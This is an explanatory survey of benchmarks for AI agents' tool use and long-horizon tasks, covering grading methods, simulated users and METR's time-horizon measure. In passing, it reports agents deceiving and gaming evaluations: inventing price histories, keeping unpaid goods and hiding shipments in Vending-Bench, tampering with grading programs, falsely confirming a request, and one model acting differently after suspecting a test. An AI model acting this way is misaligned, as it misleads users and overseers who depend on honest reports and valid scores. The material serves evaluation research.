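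Handling her request well involves most of what people mean by tool use:

- Deciding whether to use a tool. The agent's instructions contain the fare rule, but only the booking system shows what kind of ticket she has.
- Choosing the tool. The agent needs the one that looks up reservations, not the one that searches for flights.
- Filling in the arguments. It has to ask her for the reservation number.
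- Ordering the calls. The lookup must come before any change.
- Reading the result. The words "basic economy" appear among names, dates and payment details.
- Recovering from errors. If the system can't find the number, the agent should ask her to check it instead of guessing another.
- Stopping. Once the agent has explained the rule and she has no other request, it should make no further calls.

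Suppose a customer asks an agent for a flight change that the airline forbids. If the agent orders the change with the right reservation number and flight, its syntax is correct, the software accepts the call and the customer gets her flight. A test that checks only the syntax, or only whether the customer got her flight, would count this violation as a success.

### Comparing a call with a reference

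The simplest way to grade tool use is to compare the model's call with one written by the test's designers. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from 2024, made this method popular. A program splits the call into the tool's name and its arguments and checks them against the reference, or runs the call and checks the result. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of the leaderboard had 2,000 cases averaging 0.78 calls each, so some cases involve no call. Later versions added conversations with several turns.

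In the flight example, the score depends on which call the designers chose as the reference. If they treated her message as an instruction to carry out, the reference is the forbidden change, and an agent that refuses gets no credit. If the reference is the lookup and the test ends there, an agent that would go on to break the rule still passes.

This method takes few resources and detects a wrong tool or a wrong argument well. But a test that stops at the first call can't show whether the model would read the result correctly or recover from an error. Guo, Xu and colleagues argue in *MCP-AgentBench* that the leaderboard's rankings can therefore mislead people about practical work. For example, they say users report better results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from GPT-4o on complex tasks, while the leaderboard can rank them differently. Such reports are weak evidence because users choose their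 own tasks.

### Scoring the trajectory

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) grades the whole series of tool calls. It has 5,670 requests, each with a reference trajectory, and 1,228 tools from fields such as travel, finance and music. The exact match score checks only whether the names of the tools the model called match those in the reference exactly. Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the model called. A third score compares the arguments, and a model judges the final answer.

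Suppose the reference for the flight example is a single lookup of the reservation. An agent that also looks at the customer's profile fails exact match, although the extra lookup does no harm. An agent that looks up the reservation and makes the forbidden change also fails. Both score 100% on inclusion because they made the required lookup, so neither metric distinguishes them. An agent that looks up somebody else's reservation passes exact match because it used the right tool.

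Trajectory scores are more useful for finding what a model struggles with. He et al. wrote direct and indirect versions of many requests. For example, a direct request might be to sort hotels by review score, and the indirect version might be to find hotels with a good record. Claude 4's exact-match score was 84.6% on the direct versions and 44.5% on the indirect ones. The strictness of exact match can't fully explain the drop, because final-answer accuracy also fell, from 90.5% to 51.7%. However, an indirect request may have more than one reasonable answer. Scores also fell as tasks required more tools, most steeply between three and five tools.

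The main drawback of a reference trajectory is that it is usually only one of several good routes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) instead has people map all the evidence an agent may need for each of 191 tasks, and it credits a call that obtains some of that evidence or prepares the way for it. This method can measure wasted calls without requiring one route, but someone has to map the evidence for every task.

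### Required and forbidden events

Lu and colleagues specify only the events that matter. A milestone is an event that must happen, and a minefield is one that must not. In one task, a user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, and then send the message. A program finds the best match between the milestones and what the agent did, and gives each milestone a score from 0 to 1. The total is

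score = M × I

where M is the average milestone score, and I is 1 if no minefield event occurred and 0 if one did. An agent that reaches every milestone but also sets off a minefield gets nothing.

Most of the minefields are in tasks that the agent can't complete with the tools it has. In one, GPT-4 had a tool for calculating the difference between two times but no way to find out the current time. It made up a time and used the tool anyway, so it scored zero.

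In the flight example, the milestones would be looking up the reservation and telling the customer about the rule, and the minefield would be any call that changes the flight. An extra lookup doesn't lower the score, and the agent can't escape the penalty by changing the flight back afterwards. But minefields only catch harm that the designers foresaw. If the agent cancelled the customer's ticket instead, it would face no penalty unless cancelling was also a minefield.

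The method also takes a lot of skilled work. One expert wrote the scenarios for the 1,032 test cases, and another played the agent to check that the milestones and minefields made sense.

### Checking the end state

For their end-state check, Yao and colleagues compare the whole database at the end of a conversation with the database that the correct actions would have produced. They also check that the agent told the customer everything she needed to know. The score is

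r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent must get both right.

In the flight example, the correct database is the one the agent started with. If the agent moves the customer to Wednesday, cancels her ticket or gives her a voucher that she isn't entitled to, the final database differs from the correct one and the agent fails. The test's designers don't have to list these mistakes in advance. The check also detects false reports of success. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one in which an agent confirms a hotel guest's request for a quiet room but never records it.

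The weakness is that different behaviour can leave the database in the same state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which their policy forbids, and still pass. An agent that looks nothing up and refuses to change the flight would also pass. The table shows how the methods would grade five agents, assuming that the reference call and the reference trajectory are both a single lookup of the reservation.

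| What the agent does | First call | Exact match of trajectory | Milestones and minefields | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the reservation and refuses | Pass | Pass | Full score | Pass |
| Looks up the reservation and her profile, then refuses | Pass | Fail | Full score | Pass |
| Refuses without looking anything up | Fail | Fail | Partial score | Pass |
| Looks up the reservation and changes the flight | Pass | Fail | 0 | Fail |
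| Looks it up, changes the flight and changes it back | Pass | Fail | 0 | Pass |

An end-state check can also reject a legitimate solution. The imaginary airline lets any customer pay the difference to move to a better cabin, and allows flight changes for economy tickets. The agent could offer to upgrade her to economy and then move her to Wednesday. Each step follows the written rules, but the final database differs from the one the designers expected. To avoid this, designers have to write tasks with only one correct outcome, for example by specifying that the customer won't pay more. Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities.

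τ-bench tested how much an agent's success depends on a company's rules by removing them from the agent's instructions. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense. A high retail score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent follows a company's rules.

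AppWorld applies end-state checks to everyday software. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, describes it as a simulation of nine apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, with data for about 100 fictional people. Each of its 750 tasks requires the agent to write code that calls the apps, 9.8 times on average. Such an environment takes a lot of work to build. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*.

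### Simulated users

The airline's customer has to answer whatever the agent asks. Hiring people to play her in every run would be slow, so Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customers, following instructions that the agent couldn't see. With GPT-4o as the agent, a retail task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer.

The simulated customer can make mistakes too. It might agree to pay for an upgrade despite instructions to refuse it, and the agent would then fail for doing what the customer asked. Lu and colleagues checked 1,032 conversations by hand. When the simulator was given only the user's goal, it made things up in 12.4% of them and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. Also giving it example conversations and a description of what the user does and doesn't know reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%.

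*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made the customer simulator more reliable by giving it tools. In the telephone-support tasks, the agent can turn on roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on her phone. The simulator reads the phone's state instead of making it up. It made errors in 16% of these conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in the older retail tasks. With errors as frequent as in the retail tasks, even a perfect agent might score well below 100%.

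The same tasks show how much of the difficulty comes from dealing with a person. The agent's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone itself than when it had to guide the customer. These tasks check only specified conditions, such as whether the phone has service, so an agent can pass in more ways than it could if whole databases were compared. But an agent could fix the connection, also put the customer on a more expensive plan, and still pass.

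Most simulated customers are also unusually easy to deal with. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, and it found difficult behaviour in 22.6%, such as users leaving out necessary details, contradicting themselves or changing their minds. In a benchmark with such users, none of 19 models succeeded on more than 40% of tasks. Difficult users only partly explain these low scores. Success also required making all the reference calls in an acceptable order and reaching the right end state, so an agent that solved the task another way could fail.

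### An end state inferred by a model

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal wanted to check the end state of a task without having to build a working database. In their setup, one language model plays the customer and others play the tools. Another model reads the tool calls and results and keeps a record of what the database would contain. A judge then compares the final record and the conversation with what the designers specified.

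For the flight example, the designers would only have to describe the ticket, the rule and the expected outcome. Any route to that outcome would be acceptable, and the judge could also check whether the agent explained the rule. But a forbidden change would count against the agent only if the record-keeping model recorded it and the judge detected it. People checked 50 of the intermediate records and found that 92% were correct.

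The headline figure for agreement between human experts and the judge is more than 90%. Two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in only 82.7% of cases. They all agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the simulated tools had made something up, and in 94.7% on whether the simulated user had. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Although agreement among three is a stricter standard than agreement between two, the 82.7% figure is the relevant one for an agent's score because it measures agreement on task completion.

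Scores also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5 completed 85.8% of the tasks in the original set-up, 75.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, and 86.6% when Gemini also played the customer and the tools. The five models that Chuang and colleagues compared ranked in the same order each time, so the method seems good enough for ranking models that differ clearly. But a score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

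The tasks need careful checking as well. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, a customer with a balance of $100 wants the agent to show her white running shoes she can afford, and to add $200 to her balance if it is too low. The shop has a suitable pair for $139. The expected outcome is that the agent adds the $200 but shows her no shoes, because the pair costs more than her original $100. An agent that added the money and then showed her the shoes, which she could now afford, would fail.

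### Finding the part that fails

A success rate doesn't show which part of tool use went wrong, so some researchers build tasks that isolate the parts. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can work out the order of calls. Its program, FuncBenchGen, generates functions with meaningless names, and some functions need the results of others. Booking a taxi for after a tour similarly requires finding the hotel, then a nearby tour, and then the time the tour ends. The model sees what each function takes and returns, but not which functions depend on which others. The program generates new functions for every test, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

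GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2% of those that needed ten and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. If each function had the same independent chance of failing, the success rate with five functions would imply about 53% with ten and 28% with twenty. The larger tasks therefore seem to be harder at each step as well as longer.

All of GPT-5's 6,054 faulty calls named a real function and had the right number of arguments. In 79.6% of them, the model used a value it had not yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value. Maekawa and colleagues then had every function repeat all the values found so far. This gave the model no new information, but its success rate on a set of five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, so keeping track of known values was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

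These tasks make errors harder to notice than much real software does. A function given a wrong input returns a random number, which looks like a real result. A booking system would often return an error message, giving an agent a chance to notice the mistake and recover.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models call a tool when they need one and use what it returns. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks, the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember, so the answer shows whether the model used the tool's result or its memory. The other 250 tasks need no tool. Soni sorts the failures into four classes: skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result, adding invented data to the result, and calling a tool unnecessarily.

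The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, used tools correctly in 86.3% of the tasks that required them. It skipped the tool in 11.8%, ignored the result in 1.7% and invented data in 0.1%. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which more often ignored the result. Most unnecessary calls came from the two Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool in 77.7% of the tasks that needed none, while Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size, never did. This difference would not have appeared in a benchmark where every task required a tool.

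Ignoring a tool's result may not always be a mistake, since a result may be worth questioning if it contradicts good evidence the model already has. Soni's scoring rewards relying on the tool, which is right for a customer's account balance but could be wrong for a faulty source. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) take a complementary approach in *ToolRobustBench*, deliberately disturbing the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output or the environment. They found that combined disturbances caused failures that the separate ones did not explain.

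*PSE* (Cao and Liu, 2026) measures which role in an agent's tool use most affects whether it completes a task. At each step, a planner decides whether to search for tools, use one or stop, a selector picks the tool, and an executor fills in the tool's arguments. With Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles, the agent completed 33% of 600 tasks in AutomationBench's simulated business software. Cao and Liu then replaced Opus with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in one role at a time. The success rate fell to 19% with Haiku as planner, 23% as executor and 26% as selector.

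The paper's text gives somewhat lower success rates than its table, including 29% for Opus alone, but both indicate that planning is the most important role. With one run per task, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the gap between planning and execution could be partly due to chance. The planner also has more power in this design, because it can end the task too early and neither of the other models can override it.

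Cao and Liu also gave single-model agents a description of how work is done in each field, and success rose to 55% for Opus and 38% for Haiku. Haiku with the description did better than Opus without it. Cao and Liu conclude that knowledge of a field's procedures is a large part of planning. This is plausible, but the agents also received a list of the tools the test tasks required, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to search for them.

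### Tests on tool servers

Many companies now connect models to their software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in a common format, so any compatible agent can use them. Guo and colleagues selected 33 of 369 existing servers, with 188 tools in total, and wrote 600 requests. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 and had a model judge the final answers. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o averaged 27.8% and o3-mini 51.2%.

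Real servers make the tools more realistic but are hard to reset between runs, so Guo and colleagues left out any server that stores changes from one request to the next. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it rules out tasks like the flight change, where the main danger is the agent taking an action it shouldn't.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench runs MCP servers with invented records and starts every attempt with a fresh copy of them. It has 507 tasks involving simulated customers in five kinds of business, including travel and insurance. The main grader compares the final records with the expected ones. A model judges only what the records can't show, such as whether the agent warned a hotel guest that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed.

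Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average success rate, at 65.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 58.5% and GPT-5.2 at 46.3%. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 91.1% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 25.2% (its pass^20). The 12 models do not include newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

On average across the models, 77.5% of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In another 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, such as editing the wrong record or violating the policy. An agent that moved the basic economy customer to Wednesday would belong in this second group. Its mistake would not appear in a log of tool errors because all its calls would have worked.

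## Measuring action over many steps

An agent can handle the airline customer's request in a few calls, but running a shop or repairing a large program takes hundreds of actions. Researchers call such work "long-horizon", though tasks can be long in several ways.

### Five meanings of "long"

A task may have many dependent steps, which need the results of earlier ones. It may take a long time for a person or for the machine. The model's context, the text it has to keep in view, may be long. Or the agent may have to wait a long time to find out whether a decision was right.

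METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could take one problem each and finish in an hour, and a mistake on one problem doesn't affect the others. Finding a fact in ten million words isn't a long task in this sense either, because only the text is long. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

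Running time depends heavily on the model and its scaffold. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one model on the same 104 everyday tasks in different scaffolds. Although the tasks were no longer, the average running time rose from 27.6 minutes per task in a plain scaffold to 53.6 minutes in one that also divided up the work and checked and repaired the result. The score rose from 0.771 to 0.821 out of 1.

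Context length is also a separate matter. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that an agent can do a long task with a short context if its scaffold keeps summarising what has happened. A model that can read a very long text may still start every session with no memory of the last one.

The delay between an action and its effects matters most in tasks like running a business. A programmer who runs a test may learn within seconds whether a change worked, but *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards.

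### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, we set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), or

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with another success rate gives the length for that rate.

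| Success per step | 50% length | 80% length | 99% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Improving accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% means a tenth as many errors, which allows tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is a gain of less than one percentage point and would be easy to dismiss.

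One mistake often doesn't ruin a task, because agents can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined samples of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

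How bad a mistake looks also depends on the scoring. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports that on a set of scientific tasks, an agent often completed 60–70% of the required steps but failed to finish the full task. Such an attempt would get a respectable score if graded on steps and zero if graded on finished work.

### A constant rate of failure

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured length by how long a person would need. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of this human working time. The chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

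S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, since it has to succeed on both days.

The model makes a testable prediction. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32T, so the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length, and the 99% length should be about a seventieth of it.

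METR's data, mostly from software tasks, fit this only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% length of 59 minutes, so its 80% length should have been 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, rather than the predicted three.

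In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. He had seen METR's data fitted with a more flexible curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and typically about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. A k of 0.9 would make the 80% length 3.5 times shorter than the 50% length, and a k of 0.6 would make it 6.6 times shorter, so values in this range are consistent with METR's figures.

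Under this curve, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is a twentieth of what METR's own curve predicts, though the two fit the data about equally well. The choice between them therefore matters a lot to anyone who needs a reliable agent. Ord calls the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

### Why the curve can't show what happens inside a task

An agent's hazard can seem to fall over time even if it is constant within each task, because some tasks are harder than others. A falling hazard therefore doesn't prove that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 63% of the ten-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would complete 0.63², or 39%, of the twenty-minute tasks. It instead completes 47%,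 because most of its successes on the longer tasks come from the easy half.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it is quite general. A success curve that seems to show a falling hazard is compatible with a constant or even rising hazard within each task. Running each task several times gives more information, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

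Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model was given a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. If it started at 3 and the first entries were 2 and 1, the next number was 7. A 24-step task was identical to the first half of a 48-step task.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when they were half of it. Zhao also tested longer lists while still asking for only 24 numbers. This lowered success by 11.5 percentage points, although it added just 144 tokens to the prompt. Most of the drop for this model therefore seems to have come from having more to read or keep track of. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task grew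 to 96, and the longer lists explained about half of that.

The experiment tested only two open models doing sums, so the size of the effect may be quite different in other settings, such as agents doing office work. But it does show that a long task isn't always just a short task with more steps. It also suggests a remedy, because when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct number at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, errors became about as rare as in the short task. Outside a test, somebody would first have to check that the number at step 24 was correct.

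### Carrying out a plan

An agent that fails a long task may have planned badly, or planned well and made a mistake in execution. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, it gets a word and must add that word's number to a running total. If "river" is 40 and "table" is −15, the turns "river", "table", "river" should produce 40, 25 and 65.

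Models still failed. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half its runs were free of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models' collapse on puzzles like Tower of Hanoi was also a failure of execution, since they followed the right method for many moves before going wrong.

The design can also show whether errors are independent. A model's accuracy might fall in later turns because the conversation has become long, or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse the more wrong answers the history contained, even though the researchers counted only new mistakes, not wrong totals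 carried over from earlier turns. Errors therefore made further errors more likely, which violates the independence assumption in a way that hurts performance.

This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one response. At a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

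This design varies the number of steps, and the text in context grows with it. But adding 2,176 numbers in one response is not a long task by METR's criterion, because many people could each add a few and combine the totals. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-response version can be split up this way, and that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

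### Making the plan

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied planning in agents that answer questions by following links in a database of facts. To find the country where a novel's author was born, for example, an agent might go from the novel to the author, then to the birthplace and then to the country. A link to the film version might look relevant at first but not lead to the answer. Each database extract contained a route to the answer, so the agent could always succeed.

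Agents that picked the most promising link at each step did much worse as the route got longer. They often fell into a trap at the first step and rarely recovered. Keeping several routes open helped a little, but looking ahead to where each link led helped much more. All the strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when they forced a bad one.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the claim that an agent which judges each step only by how good it looks now will do badly when early choices are hard to undo. Their broader conclusion, that reasoning is not planning, is too strong because they define reasoning as choosing whatever scores best at the current step. A person who thinks "if I follow this link, I'll get stuck" is reasoning and also looking ahead. The paper's main diagnosis also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

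### Office work across several applications

Toolathlon tests longer tool use with 108 tasks in 32 applications, including Gmail, Notion and Google Calendar. The applications contain realistic data, such as a course website with a list of students. An agent might have to collect homework from an inbox, match it to the class list and enter the marks. Tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, and a program checks the result. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed data from 22 models, of which Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 38.6%. Stronger models have appeared since.

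Every model attempted each task three times. In 22.5% of model-task combinations, the model both succeeded and failed at least once, so it evidently had some ability to do the task. Lee used these cases to study why runs fail. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by related models, and scored how closely each run matched the list on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task.

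The gap between successful and failed runs was not statistically detectable halfway through, and became clear only after about three quarters of the run. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was also 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it. Lee concludes that agents fail because they gradually drift away from successful paths.

The results fit that explanation, but the drift could also be a symptom of some other, earlier mistake. An agent that has entered the wrong date, for example, may start trying unusual tools because the task is already going badly. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but it doesn't rule out this possibility. A stronger test would be to insert unnecessary calls at random and see whether more runs fail, much as Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers.

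Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that match the list least, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. This could be useful even if drift is only a symptom of failure and not a cause.

Toolathlon tasks are long mainly because they take many steps. But a low score may also come from a lack of knowledge about how one of the 604 tools works, so it is weaker evidence about the ability to do long tasks than a failure at adding up numbers would be.

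### Running a simulated business

Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to measure whether an agent stays coherent over a long period. Each part of the job is simple, but they found that performance often deteriorated as the run went on.

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets a vending machine and $500 to run it for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. An agent that agrees to a high price for its first order of cola will earn less on every can without seeing an error message. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

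GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's total. This estimate is a calculation, not a result from human players, so it shows room for improvement but not how well a typical person would do.

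This test is long in its number of steps, its millions of tokens of text and, above all, the delays between a decision and its effects. It also measures several things that have little to do with length, including bargaining and willingness to deceive. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Only money counts towards the score, so an honest agent could rank lower than a dishonest one that was no more coherent.

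An agent may also recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled details from the paper about the benchmark and suspected that its suppliers were fake and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. It was also weak at bargaining, so we can't tell how much its suspicion lowered its rank. Still, the low rank may not reflect how it would run a business it believed to be real.

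Andon Labs has also tested models by having them run real businesses, in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each one. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so the ranking seems to have rewarded spending little. Many human founders would also have no results after three days. When feedback is slow, a test has to run long enough to include it, and a simulation can cover a year in much less time.

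### Long software work

Researchers usually use software tasks to test agents on work that would take a person hours or days. Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, tests how well agents complete tasks by typing commands. A task might be to find out why a web server won't start, correct its settings and leave it running.

Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests agents on larger projects. An agent can run an existing program but can't see its source code, and it has to write a new program that behaves the same way. If the original converts dates between calendars, the agent can enter a few dates, work out the rules and write its own version. It may then find that the two programs give different results for leap years, and fixing that may break something else. As in METR's debugging example, each problem depends on what the agent has done so far.

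Both benchmarks can include tasks with many dependent steps and long human working times, but feedback usually comes quickly because the agent can run its program after every change and compare the output with the intended result. This makes mistakes much easier to fix than in the vending business, where nobody tells the agent that it paid too much. A high score on long software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent could manage equally long work with slow or unclear feedback.

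The difficulty of such tasks also depends on both their length and the knowledge they require. A model can rebuild a widely discussed program more easily if it remembers the code, and a task may take a person a week because it involves an obscure file format rather than many steps. Human working time combines these sources of difficulty in a single number.

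## Human working time as a scale of task difficulty

METR, a research nonprofit, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert two hours.

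METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why it measures task difficulty in human working time. Agents often seemed to have the knowledge and skill for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together, and the time an expert needed strongly predicted whether an agent would succeed. Hours are also easier to understand than a benchmark percentage. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's chart of time horizons helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

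### From timed experts to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent might have to write a function, or train a model to sort data into categories. Each task is self-contained, and a program grades the result.

To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals in these fields and times them. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts.

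The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for n times is the nth root of their product. Suppose three people finish in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after five. The failed attempt doesn't count, so the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be higher, at 2 hours 20 minutes, because one slow person affects it more.

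If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of METR's 228 tasks (about 66) had no valid measured time.

The agent then attempts each task six times. A run's score can be too high, for example if the agent tampers with the grading program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag such runs, and several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores.

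Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. Each agent has its own values of a and b, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The 50% horizon is therefore the t for which a = b log₂(t), which is 2^(a/b) minutes.

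Take an agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2^7, or 128 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so

log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.386) / 0.6 ≈ 4.69

and the 80% horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the agent's odds by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The curve therefore gives it a 65% chance on a task of 64 minutes and a 35% chance on one of 256 minutes.

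Many of the tasks are variants of each other, and a large group of variants could dominate the fit. METR sorts the tasks into 79 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

To find the trend, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points to lie on a line.

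### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long an agent can work on its own. An agent that succeeds usually needs much less time.

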